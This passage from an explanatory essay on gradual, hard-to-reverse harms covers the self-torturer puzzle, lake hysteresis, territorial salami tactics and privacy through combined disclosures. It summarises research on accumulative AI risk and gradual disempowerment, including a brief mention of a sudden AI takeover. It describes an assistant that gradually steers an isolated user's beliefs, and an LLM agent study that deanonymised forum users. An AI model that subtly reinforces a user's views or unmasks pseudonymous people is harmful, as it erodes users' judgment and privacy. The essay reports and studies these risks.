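Quinn's own solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it unless new information turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a version by the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which the wearer keeps to the plan because they would later regret dropping it. The exact setting matters little, as long as it combines a good sum of money with bearable pain. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that a wearer who never made a plan and drifted to 1,000 has also made a mistake, which a theory about keeping to plans can't explain.

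Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) argue in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that the mistake lies in the whole series, not in any one step. A life without much pain is a vague goal, like writing a good book. No particular evening of work is essential to the book, so an author can reasonably go out tonight, but an author who reasons this way every night will never finish. Similarly, the wearer must turn down the money at some point before the pain gets too bad, and may do so even though accepting it would always be better at that moment. On this view, no particular setting is the right place to stop.

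White replies that this permission needs limits. Suppose a nuclear plant near the author's office starts to leak, and the author could write just as well at home. Writing at the office would still be work on the book, but staying there would plainly be wrong.

White thinks the wearer should take a step only if it could have belonged to a plan that made sense at the start, even if the wearer never made such a plan. To find one, White borrows Erik Carlson's method of stopping at the highest setting that the wearer prefers to every lower one. If neighbouring settings are too alike to compare, the wearer can compare every fiftieth setting instead. For example, if 300 is better than 0, 50, 100 and so on up to 250, but 350 is clearly worse than one of those, the wearer should stop at 300.

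Chrisoula Andreou's *Choosing Well* (2023) is less exact about where to stop. The wearer sorts the outcomes into categories, such as fantastic and terrible, and may stop anywhere in the best category.

Budolfson doubts that a real person could use any of this advice, because someone who has never lived with the pain or the money can't know in advance where the best settings are. Budolfson suggests carrying on until the best point has clearly passed, and then stopping. Overshooting does little harm because things get worse gradually. With the invented numbers above, a wearer who noticed only at setting 150 would have lost about 5 of the 100 units.

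### When one contribution seems to make no difference

The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) uses Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer to help explain slow action on climate change. But the self-torturer can decide alone to stop, whereas no single driver or government can decide this for everyone who shares the climate.

*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water they could send to ten thousand men suffering from thirst in a desert. If everybody gives, each man gets a pint. One person's pint gives each man about one extra drop, which he would not notice, so it is hard to see why that person should give it.

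Some philosophers answer that giving makes a person part of a group that relieves suffering. Nefsky objects that this is a good reason to give only if the pint helps the group, which is the point in doubt. A satisfactory answer has to explain how a single pint could help. Nefsky thinks a pint can bring the result closer even if it does not decide the result by itself.

### A lake with a threshold

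In some systems, a single small contribution may decide the result. Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds algae, which can turn a clear lake murky. A common model of a shallow lake is

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water, a is the inflow, and b is the rate at which phosphorus leaves the water, for instance by flowing out or sinking. The last term is phosphorus that returns from the mud on the bottom. It is tiny while x is small, climbs fastest when x is around 0.6, and then levels off towards 1.

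Suppose b is 0.52 and four farms start up one at a time beside a clean lake, each adding 0.02 to the inflow. The lake settles before the next farm starts. Later the farms stop one at a time.

| Farms | Inflow | Phosphorus as farms arrive | Phosphorus as farms stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

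With up to three farms, the lake stays fairly clean, and if one of them stopped, the phosphorus would fall back to its earlier level. The fourth farm adds no more than each of the others did, but phosphorus rises more than eightfold because the inflow has passed 0.074, the most this lake can take and still stay clear. The lake then shows hysteresis. It clears again only if the inflow falls below 0.0196, so it stays murky even after three of the four farms have stopped.

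Even the fourth farm's arrival is reversible at first. When the farm starts, the lake's phosphorus level, x, is still 0.17, and it rises slowly. If the farm stops before x reaches 0.5, the lake returns to 0.17, but if it stops later, x keeps rising anyway and settles at 1.37.

Budolfson's advice to the self-torturer would be dangerous here, because x might already be above 0.5 by the time anyone could tell that the best point had passed. The lake also changes the question about the pint of water, because a farmer who doesn't know whether there are already three other farms or none can't assume that one more will make no difference.

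A lake can jump only if b is below about 0.65. Above that, extra phosphorus leaves the lake faster than it causes the mud to release more, so each inflow has one settled level. Between 0.5 and 0.65, a lake that has jumped recovers only at a lower inflow than the one that made it jump. The gap between the two inflows is small near the top of this range. With b at 0.6, the lake jumps at an inflow of 0.102 and recovers at 0.090. Near 0.5, it needs a much lower inflow to recover.

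Below 0.5, stopping all inflow is not enough, because the mud releases enough phosphorus to keep the lake murky. At 0.45, a lake that had already jumped would settle at 1.60 even with no farms. People would have to remove phosphorus another way, such as by dredging the mud. The University of Basel's lecture slides *The Economics of Shallow Lakes* therefore distinguish reversible from irreversible hysteresis.

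### One real lake, and a dispute about the rest

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands was clear until the 1960s, with plants growing on much of the bottom. The plants collapsed around the end of that decade, when phosphorus rose past roughly 0.15 to 0.20 milligrams per litre. From 1979 the authorities removed phosphorus from sewage and flushed the lake with cleaner water. The plants spread widely again only in the 1990s, when phosphorus was down to about 0.10 milligrams per litre. Marten Scheffer and colleagues used the lake as an example of hysteresis in *Catastrophic Shifts in Ecosystems* (2001).

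The match with the model is good but not conclusive. Fishermen also removed much of the lake's bream, a fish that stirs up the mud, so the fall in phosphorus may not explain the whole recovery. A lake that responds slowly can also appear to have hysteresis.

Ecologists disagree about how common such thresholds are. In 2005 Arne Schröder and colleagues reviewed experiments on whether an ecosystem can settle into more than one stable state under the same conditions. Of the 21 experiments they judged suitable as tests, 13 found more than one stable state and eight did not.

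Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues rarely detected a threshold in 36 meta-analyses covering more than 4,600 measured effects (*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, 2020). The effects mostly grew larger and more variable as environmental pressure increased. But even modest random variation was enough to hide thresholds the researchers had built into simulated data, so the scarcity of detected thresholds is weak evidence that few exist. Whether the theory of two stable states applies to shallow lakes is also disputed. In 2023, Thomas Davidson and colleagues examined about 900 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found that the theory did not help explain long-term patterns in their algae.

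A regulator who doesn't know whether a lake has a threshold can't count on seeing a warning before the lake changes abruptly. Even without an abrupt change, steady damage can add up to a large loss, as it did in the marshes.

### Gradual harm from AI

Some researchers think AI could harm a whole society through many small changes. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which AI worsens manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. A society can survive each of these alone, but together they weaken its institutions and people's trust in them, until a shock that the society could once have absorbed makes it collapse. The lake lost its margin in a similar way before the fourth farm arrived. Kasirzadeh's argument is conceptual and rests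 on a scenario, so it doesn't show how close any real society is to such a collapse.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without any sudden shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Each time an organisation replaces people with AI, it depends on people a little less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

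Competition makes it hard for one firm or country to hold back, and when people lose influence in one area, their influence in another can weaken too. For example, companies that no longer need workers could lobby for laws that workers would oppose. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone.

A firm that replaces a clerk could hire the clerk back a month later. Reversal becomes difficult when the people who want it have lost their wages, their political influence or, if their skills have faded, the ability to do the work.

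*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides this argument into stages. People hand over important decisions to AI, then lose real influence, and then lose any realistic way to regain it. Their disempowerment is permanent only after this last stage. Each stage needs its own evidence, because a society could delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, alternatives to its AI systems, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Examples of delegation are easy to find today, but they are weak evidence about whether the later stages will follow.

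*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) also considers individual users. In one example, a user repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the assistant adapts to the explanations the user accepts, and the user may find it harder to consider other explanations. A reviewer who read the answers one at a time might approve them all. Similarly, every post in a social media feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows only a narrow range of views.

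Li and colleagues cite mixed evidence from social media. In one study, people who got positive responses when they expressed moral outrage became more likely to express it later. In another, heavier social media use was associated with better mood for some adolescents and worse mood for others. Research on AI companions has found that they briefly reduce loneliness. Li and colleagues therefore treat lasting harm from repeated AI use as a hypothesis to test.

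### Whether institutions would notice in time

One objection is that people do notice gradual harm and act on it. Massachusetts passed a law to protect its coastal wetlands in 1963, Connecticut did the same in 1969, and losses then slowed sharply. Smog in Los Angeles, another of Odum's examples, built up with each additional factory and car, but regulators later reduced it greatly even as the number of cars grew. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's largest effects on the economy and society will take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

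A late correction can achieve less when the damage lasts longer. Smog clears soon after emissions fall, so Los Angeles could act late and still recover most of what it had lost. The wetland laws protected the remaining marshes but did not restore those already lost.

Slow harm from AI may also be hard to recognise. Li and colleagues point out that it may involve no single event that draws attention, and that its cause can be unclear. If a user of an AI assistant becomes more isolated, the assistant may have contributed, or the user may have turned to it because of the isolation. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for a long time and compare them with a suitable comparison group.

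Another reply, based on the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, is that gradual disempowerment would weaken the people and institutions that would have to correct it. Losing marshland did not stop Connecticut's voters and legislators from doing their jobs. This is a serious difficulty for correcting disempowerment, but people could still act while they had most of their influence. Connecticut acted after losing about half of its marshes, which surveyors could measure in acres. There is no agreed measure of how much influence people have lost to AI, so a government would find it hard to tell how long it could safely wait.

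## Gradual territorial gains and the fait accompli

Unlike the people who filled in New England's marshes, a government that wants a neighbour's territory may deliberately take it in pieces too small for the neighbour to fight over.

*Salami tactics* are a series of gains at a rival's expense, each too small to provoke serious resistance. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the 1940s to have cut away his rivals "like slices of salami". A *fait accompli* is a gain that one side makes without the other's consent and before the other can respond. The other side must then accept the new situation or try to reverse it. Each slice in salami tactics is a fait accompli, but a fait accompli can also be a single move, such as Egyptian president Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 (War on the Rocks).

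Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), compares salami tactics to a child whose parents have said not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, wades about, and goes a little deeper. Each time, the parents have to decide whether this is really different from what they have just allowed. Promises to defend a border are vague in the same way, because no government starts a war when a few drunken soldiers wander across. A rival can therefore try a small trespass, call it an accident if anyone resists, and go further if nobody does.

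### Why no single slice is worth a fight

Suppose a territory is worth 100 units to its defender. A rival takes it in ten slices worth 10 units each, and resisting any slice would do the defender 15 units of harm. A defender who weighs each slice separately against that harm will give way ten times and lose the whole territory.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what resistance achieves. The table assumes that it always works but never recovers earlier slices.

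| Slices already lost | Value still held | Net gain if resisting saves only the next slice | Net gain if resisting ends the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −5 | 85 |
| 5 | 50 | −5 | 35 |
| 8 | 20 | −5 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | −5 | −5 |

The defender is right to give way if the rival will try again next year, because saving all ten slices would mean losses of at least 150. But if one act of resistance would end the campaign, the defender should resist at the first slice, when there is most left to save.

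In practice the defender doesn't know how far the rival means to go or whether resistance will work. Maass's model covers both. The defender should accept a fait accompli if

r > v(i + x)

Here r is the cost of retaliating, v is the chance that retaliation reverses the gain, i is the value of what the rival has just taken, and x is the further loss the defender expects from giving way.

Suppose the rival will either stop after one slice or go on to take all ten. If retaliation is certain to work, the defender should resist when there is at least a 6% chance that the rival will go on. The threshold rises to 22% if retaliation works half the time, and to 72% if it works one time in five. If it works less than 15% of the time, the defender should give way even if the rival is certain to take everything.

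A rival can get away with more by making each gain hard to reverse or by persuading the defender that it will be the last. Russia did both in Crimea in 2014. Soldiers in unmarked uniforms quickly seized the parliament, airports and military bases, while President Vladimir Putin called them local "self-defense groups" and presented the operation as a humanitarian mission.

A defender may also resist to protect its reputation. Schelling argues that the United States had to defend West Berlin partly because the Soviet Union would otherwise not have believed American promises elsewhere. In the example, if giving up one slice would encourage someone else to take something worth 6, the slice is effectively worth 16, and the defender does better to resist. But a government can't treat every islet as a test of its reputation. Schelling warns that if Congress passed a solemn resolution for every small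 place, such resolutions would lose their value.

### When each gain makes the taker stronger

Territory can also supply soldiers, money and bases, so giving some up may make it harder to defend the rest. Fearon (1996) models this in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Each year one state, the taker, redraws the boundary, and the other either accepts the change or starts a war. The winner of the war gets all the territory permanently. In the simplest version, the taker's chance of winning equals the share of territory it held before its latest grab, because it has not had time to use the new land.

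Fearon shows that the most the taker can grab each year without provoking war is

c(1 − δ)²

where c is the defender's cost of war and δ is how much the defender values next year compared with this year. Suppose all the territory together yields 1 a year, c is 2 and δ is 0.9. The taker can then grab 0.02, or 2% of the territory, each year.

To see why, suppose a defender holds half the territory. Owning everything for ever is worth 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), so a war with an even chance of winning is worth 5 − 2 = 3. If the defender accepts a 2% grab, it has 0.48 this year. It could still fight next year with a 48% chance of winning, which would be worth 4.8 − 2 = 2.8 then and 2.52 now. Adding 0.48 and 2.52 also gives 3, so the defender has no reason to fight now. After 25 such grabs it has nothing left, though fighting would not have been better in any year.

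In the first example, where the slices had a fixed size, looking ahead saved the defender. Here it makes the slices smaller but doesn't prevent them. If territory added nothing to military strength, the taker could seize 20% at once but would have to stop there. Because territory does add strength, the defender gives up only 2% at a time, but the taker never stops taking more.

How far the taker gets depends on how much strength each gain brings. If strength rises half as fast as territory, the taker in this example stops at 90%, or at 60% if the defender's losses from war are a quarter as large. If strength rises faster than territory, Fearon finds that a state that starts clearly ahead ends up with all or nearly all of the territory.

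Gradual concession can give way to war when the taker can't take territory in small enough pieces. In the example, the defender would fight rather than give up 5% at once. A taker who is fairly content would leave the boundary alone, but one who would rather fight than accept the current boundary will start a war. The same can happen with land such as a river crossing or the Golan Heights, where a small gain brings a large military advantage. Both sides might prefer to war a deal in which the taker gets the land and promises not to exploit it militarily, but nobody could enforce the promise.

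The states in Fearon's model know each other's costs of war and chances of winning exactly, and they value the future equally. Maass notes, as Chadefaux (2011) did in *Bargaining over power*, that war becomes possible if states value the future differently. Real governments also misjudge how much a rival will tolerate.

### How states have taken territory since 1918

The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory by fait accompli, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). His article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) reports only 13 cases in the same period in which a publicly declared threat made a state hand over territory.

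The ratio depends on how Altman coded the cases. He counted a seizure if a state's forces occupied land and meant to keep it, which excludes raids. Threats had to be public, so a state that gave up land after a private warning would not appear among the 13. The ratio also compares numbers of gains, not rates of success, and states may have tried seizures more often than threats. Each seizure is counted as a separate case, so the totals don't show how many belonged to a series.

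Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024. According to the summary in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, whereas today they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid war. But miscalculated faits accomplis have started many of the wars since 1945. For example, Argentina's rulers seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, believing that Britain would not fight for them. Britain retook the islands in ten weeks, and about 900 people died.

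Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also fits the idea that larger attacks meet more resistance. In 2014, Ukraine had ordered its forces in Crimea not to resist. In 2022 it fought from the first day, and Western governments sent it weapons on a scale they had refused before. Ukraine's army was also much stronger by then, so the size of the attack is only part of the explanation.

### Island-building in the South China Sea

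China, Vietnam, Taiwan, the Philippines and others have overlapping claims to the reefs and islets of the South China Sea. The two main island groups are the Paracels in the north and the Spratlys farther south.

| Date | What China did | New land |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Drove South Vietnamese forces out of the Paracels | – |
| 1988 | Occupied several Spratly reefs and fought Vietnam at one of them | – |
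| 1995 | Put up huts on stilts at Mischief Reef, which it called shelters for fishermen | – |
| 2012 | Took control of Scarborough Shoal after a standoff with the Philippines | – |
| 2013–2015 | Built artificial islands on seven Spratly reefs | About 3,200 acres (13 km²) |
| 2025–2026 | Built an artificial island on Antelope Reef in the Paracels | About 1,500 acres (6 km²) |

In 1995 China could have taken down the huts it had built on Mischief Reef within days. Twenty years later the reef was an island with a runway under construction. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that the reef lay in waters where the Philippines held the resource rights, but China rejected the ruling and stayed. President Xi Jinping had said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratlys, yet it later installed missiles there.

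Antelope Reef was mostly under water before China's recent construction. Ellis-Jones (2026), in *China's Massive New Artificial Island In The South China Sea Emerges*, puts its new size at 1,500 acres, nearly half the area China built on all seven Spratly reefs. China had finished the first phase by August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China completes first stage of work at disputed South China Sea reef* (2026). Satellite images from 25 September showed workers preparing the ground for a full-scale runway. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese work gathering pace on Antelope Reef in South China Sea* (2026) expects the first landing by mid-2027.

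The Global Times article *China Carries Out Artificial Island Building on Antelope Reef* (2026, in Chinese) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the work necessary construction on China's own territory to improve residents' living conditions. State media also mention weather forecasting and research. Military analysts expect the reef to become one of China's most important offshore bases, which would help protect the approaches to its nuclear submarines on Hainan. The runway makes this plausible, though in early October the same analyst had not yet seen any digging for the fuel and ammunition stores such a base would need.

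Maass treats China's construction in the Spratlys as salami tactics. The building work fits that description well, because no single load of sand was worth a war, but the fighting in 1974 and 1988 fits it less well. China had held the area around Antelope Reef for half a century before it built an island there in 2025, so the island is better seen as an example of Fearon's model, in which an earlier gain makes its holder stronger. Vietnam has also been building in the Spratlys, and by early 2025 it had created about 70% as much new land there as China had, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, an American research project.

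None of this shows that Chinese leaders planned the whole series in advance. Maass's definition doesn't require a plan, because a government can also take opportunities as they come up.

### Why recovering a place costs more than holding it

Seizing territory shifts the decision whether to risk a fight from the side that takes it to the side that had been defending it. Schelling illustrates this with two cars. A driver who parks across the road only has to sit there, and anyone who wants to get past must choose to crash. To make the parked driver move, the other would have to approach so fast that only the parked driver could still prevent a collision. Schelling also retells a story in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was reminded that Berlin was not worth a war to him either. He supposedly replied, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

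Schelling calls a threat meant to make someone act, rather than refrain from acting, *compellence*. A demand that an occupier leave is compellent, so it needs a deadline and has to specify how far the occupier must withdraw, whereas a demand to stay out needs no date and is easy to understand. The occupier must also believe that no further demand will follow. By the time it is told to leave, it may have dug trenches and brought in guns, and its leaders would be humiliated if they left.

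Indian troops used to leave their high posts near Kargil, in Kashmir, for the winter. In 1999, Pakistani forces moved onto the heights while they were away. India recovered most of the ground in about two months, but more than 500 of its soldiers died. It has since kept troops there all year, which is expensive, but far less so than another such campaign.

### Tripwires, red lines and limits on the total

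A *tripwire* is a small force that can't stop an attack but whose defeat would draw its government into the fight. In the 1960s the United States had about 7,000 troops in West Berlin, surrounded by a far larger Soviet army. Schelling describes what they could do: "Bluntly, they can die." No American president could easily have backed down after their deaths. The Philippines has used a smaller tripwire. In 1999 it ran an old warship aground on Second Thomas Shoal, near Mischief Reef, and put a few marines aboard. Chinese vessels have blocked and rammed the boats that supply them, but for more than two decades China did not storm the ship.

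Tripwires have to be in place before the rival arrives, and no country can keep one on every reef. Putting troops on disputed land can also look like a seizure. Maass thinks tripwires are weaker than forces that can hold the ground, because a tripwire still depends on someone's willingness to go to war afterwards.

A public *red line* is a government's announcement of what it will not accept. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) describes crises as contests between a challenger that tries to gain by fait accompli and an opponent that sets red lines to prevent it. The usual objection to an exact line is that the challenger learns how far it can safely go. If the defender in the first example announced that it would fight over any single loss of 15 or more, the rival could take slices of 14 and finish in eight steps instead of ten.

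This objection is good against a limit on each step but weaker against a limit on the total. If the defender will accept a total loss of no more than 30, the rival can take three slices of 10 but then has to stop, however small the next slice would be. The rival may well take all 30, but without a limit it might take 100.

The limit works only if the rival believes the defender will enforce it. By resisting the fourth slice, the defender would still lose 15 to protect something worth 10. But with 70 left to protect, resisting makes sense if it has at least a 21% chance of ending the campaign. If the defender had set the limit at a loss of 80, only 20 would be left, and resisting would need at least a 75% chance. An early limit is therefore more believable than a late one. The limit also has to cover every kind of gain, because a rival barred from building another island could send more patrols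 instead.

Schelling suggests that a government that can't draw exact lines could sometimes react when it doesn't have to. If it had only a 20% chance of resisting each slice, a rival would have about an 11% chance of taking ten without resistance. But a government that reacts unpredictably may start a war over a real accident.

Maass recommends reducing the burden of retaliation, for instance by using sanctions. If the burden of responding were 8 instead of 15, and the response were sure to reverse the gain, even one slice would be worth resisting. But sanctions often punish a state without reversing its gains. Russia kept Crimea even though its prime minister estimated that sanctions had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015.

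## Disclosed information that becomes revealing when combined

A hospital that publishes a table can delete it the next day, but readers will still know what was in it, and some will have kept copies. A check that tests only whether the hospital can delete the table would therefore approve publication, even though the disclosure can't be undone.

The *mosaic effect* occurs when facts that reveal little separately identify a person or expose a secret when combined. Suppose a hospital reports that it treated one woman in her forties for a rare disease in March. The local paper mentions that a head teacher, aged 43, spent that month in hospital, and a charity for people with the disease thanks her school for a collection. Nobody has named the patient, and the three publishers may never have heard of each other, but anyone who sees all three items can make a good guess at who she is.

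Each new release of information can let readers work out more, but deleting an old release doesn't reduce what they can work out. The disclosure can sometimes be compensated for, as when a bank replaces a leaked card number, but this isn't possible for facts such as a date of birth, which can't be reissued.

### How many facts identify a person

A *bit* is the amount of information that halves the number of people who could match a description. Halving eight billion 33 times leaves about one, so it takes roughly 33 bits to identify one person in the world. A fact that is true of one person in n carries log₂ n bits. If facts are independent, meaning that one doesn't help predict another, their bits add.

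| Fact about an invented person | How many share it | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the United States | 1 in 23.5 | 4.6 | 340 million |
| Lives in a ZIP code (postcode) with 10,000 residents | 1 in 34,000 | 15.1 | 10,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 5,000 |
| Has her birthday on 15 March | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | 14 |
| Was born in 1980 | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | 0.17 |

The final 0.17 is the average number of other people who would fit the whole description, so about 84% of people described in this much detail would be the only match. The facts total about 35 bits of information. With 33 bits there would be about one other match on average, so an investigator needs a few more than that.

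Facts about a person overlap. Somebody who lives in a retirement village is probably old, so their year of birth adds fewer than 6.3 bits. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook calculates that ZIP code, sex and birth date together give 29.7 bits, but he assumes that they are independent, which he acknowledges is a simplification. Identifying one American takes between 28 and 29 bits.

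Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, sex and birth date together probably made 87% of Americans unique, or 216 million of 248 million people. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, the share fell to 53% when town replaced ZIP code, and to 18% when county did. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* used the 2000 census and put the share for ZIP code, sex and birth date at 63%. The gap between 87% and 63% is large for a hospital estimating how many of its patients are at risk, but both estimates are well over half.

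To name a person whose combination of facts is unique, someone has to find another list that has the same facts with names attached. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used a voter list with 54,805 names. Its two sexes, five ZIP codes and century of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, or nearly seven for every voter. In 1997, Sweeney had used the same three facts to find the health records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous data.

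The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that such cases should not count against removing identifying details in general. The example partly supports this, since about 60 women would fit the description if the publisher gave only the year of birth. But omitting the full date protects the woman only until somebody else publishes her birthday.

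### Film ratings and forum posts

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, replacing the subscribers' names with numbers. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov reported that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers, even if two of the eight were wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%.

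The researchers then compared the Netflix data with about 50 public profiles on the film site IMDb and found two convincing matches, which they could not confirm. The study is therefore strong evidence that people's tastes are distinctive, but weak evidence of how many subscribers a stranger could have identified. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit, but copies of the data from the first are still in circulation.

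The Netflix ratings were in a table, but most of what people disclose about themselves is ordinary text, which used to take an investigator hours to go through. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this work. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and cost $1 to $4 per person.

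These users had never tried to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower than 67% for people who do. A harder test used interviews with scientists, with some identifying details removed by the publisher. The agent named nine of 33 scientists correctly, as far as Lermen and colleagues could tell, and two wrongly.

Results also depended heavily on how much people had disclosed. When Lermen and colleagues allowed only one wrong match in a hundred, their method linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct professional profile, while an adapted version of the Netflix method linked 0.1%. For people who discussed films in different Reddit communities, the new method linked only 2.8%.

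Lermen and colleagues stress that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly make the search less work. Someone who wrote under a pseudonym in 2015 may have been right to think that nobody would spend a day piecing their comments together. Now that the search is easier, that person can delete the account but not the copies other people have made.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

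In 2010, the US Census Bureau assumed that tables of totals would disclose nothing about any individual. It released individual records only for a 10% sample, and only for areas with at least 100,000 people. But it published tables for single census blocks, some of which had one resident.

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the census tables revealed individual records. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table showed that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and another that he was not Hispanic. No single table contained the full description, but anyone could assemble it by combining the tables.

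For larger blocks, a program treats every published number as an equation and looks for sets of records that satisfy them all. If there is only one, the program has recovered the records with certainty, without seeing any confidential data. Using 34 of the 180 sets of tables, Abowd and colleagues found a single solution for 70% of inhabited blocks, which had 97 million residents. An earlier run without two of the tables on race had recovered the records of only 83 million people, so adding those two tables exposed another 14 million.

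The rebuilt records have no names. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) argues that reconstruction is not in itself a disclosure, and that how well people can be named depends on the quality of outside data. Abowd and colleagues matched the records to lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, then checked how often the matches correctly revealed a person's race and ethnicity. The table shows the results for the most accurate list, which they took from the census itself as a worst case.

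| People the attacker tried to identify | Correct with rebuilt records | Correct by guessing the block's most common answer | Correct by guessing in proportion to the block's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a match (268 million) | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| People who stood out in their block (2.4 million) | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The people who stood out were the only ones of their sex and age group in their block, were not of its most common race or ethnicity, and lived where the tables allowed only one solution. Using lists that companies sold around 2010, the attacker could try only 587,000 of these people but was still right 95.4% of the time.

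The attack does better than guessing for the people at risk, though critics are right that it does no better across the population as a whole. In a block where nearly everyone is white, guessing "white" is right for nearly everyone but wrong for exactly the people whom the tables expose. With ages grouped, only one reconstruction fits the tables for 97 million people, contrary to the claim in Muralidhar's (2022) *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number fit. Across the whole country, two reconstructions could differ in at most 20.1% of the records.

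Many people wouldn't mind a stranger learning their race. Abowd and colleagues use it as an example and point out that the same method could reveal whether a child was adopted or whether a couple was same-sex.

### What differential privacy promises

In 2020, 96.7% of the people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, were white. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can guess that she is white with 96.7% confidence, even if she never answered the census. The Census Bureau can't publish useful statistics without allowing guesses like this, but it can limit how much more people learn about her because her answers are in the data.

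*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, turns this into an exact condition:

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

The limit must hold for every person and every possible result, whether that person's data is added or removed. The number ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

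Publishers meet the condition by adding random noise. For a simple count, the standard method changes the figure by 1/ε on average, which is 10 at ε = 0.1. An error of that size matters little for a town with 4,000 pensioners, where the published count might be 3,991, but it makes the count useless for a block with three, where the published count might be 14.

One noisy count protects people well, but many may not. Someone who got the same count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and reduce the typical error from 10 to about 1. The publisher therefore has to keep track of the total loss, and the simplest rule is to add up the epsilons. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that a certain person is or isn't in the data:

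| Releases at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | Most certain the reader could become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 30 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% |

Each release would pass a limit of 0.1, but the guarantee for all 100 together provides almost no protection. The benefits office's limit of 5 staff-days per step had the same problem.

The simple sum is often too pessimistic, because it assumes that every release gives the person away as much as it possibly could. In practice the noise sometimes points towards the truth and sometimes away from it, so the losses partly cancel. In 2010 Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan published a tighter bound, known as advanced composition. For k releases, it is

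ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

Here δ is a small added probability that the guarantee fails. With 100 releases at ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, the formula gives 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3, compared with 10 for the simple sum. The reader could still become 99.8% certain. For fewer than 35 such releases, the simple sum is smaller, so the publisher would use that.

### A budget that a publisher can enforce

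A publisher can set a total epsilon in advance, subtract each release's epsilon from it and stop when nothing is left. This works because the maximum privacy loss from a release depends only on its noise, regardless of what readers already know or what the publisher releases later. It also helps that one organisation holds the data and approves every release. The benefits office had neither advantage, because the tax office could make going back harder without telling anyone. A plan's recovery budget has to allow for such changes. A privacy budget also never refills, so withdrawing a table doesn't restore the epsilon used to release it.

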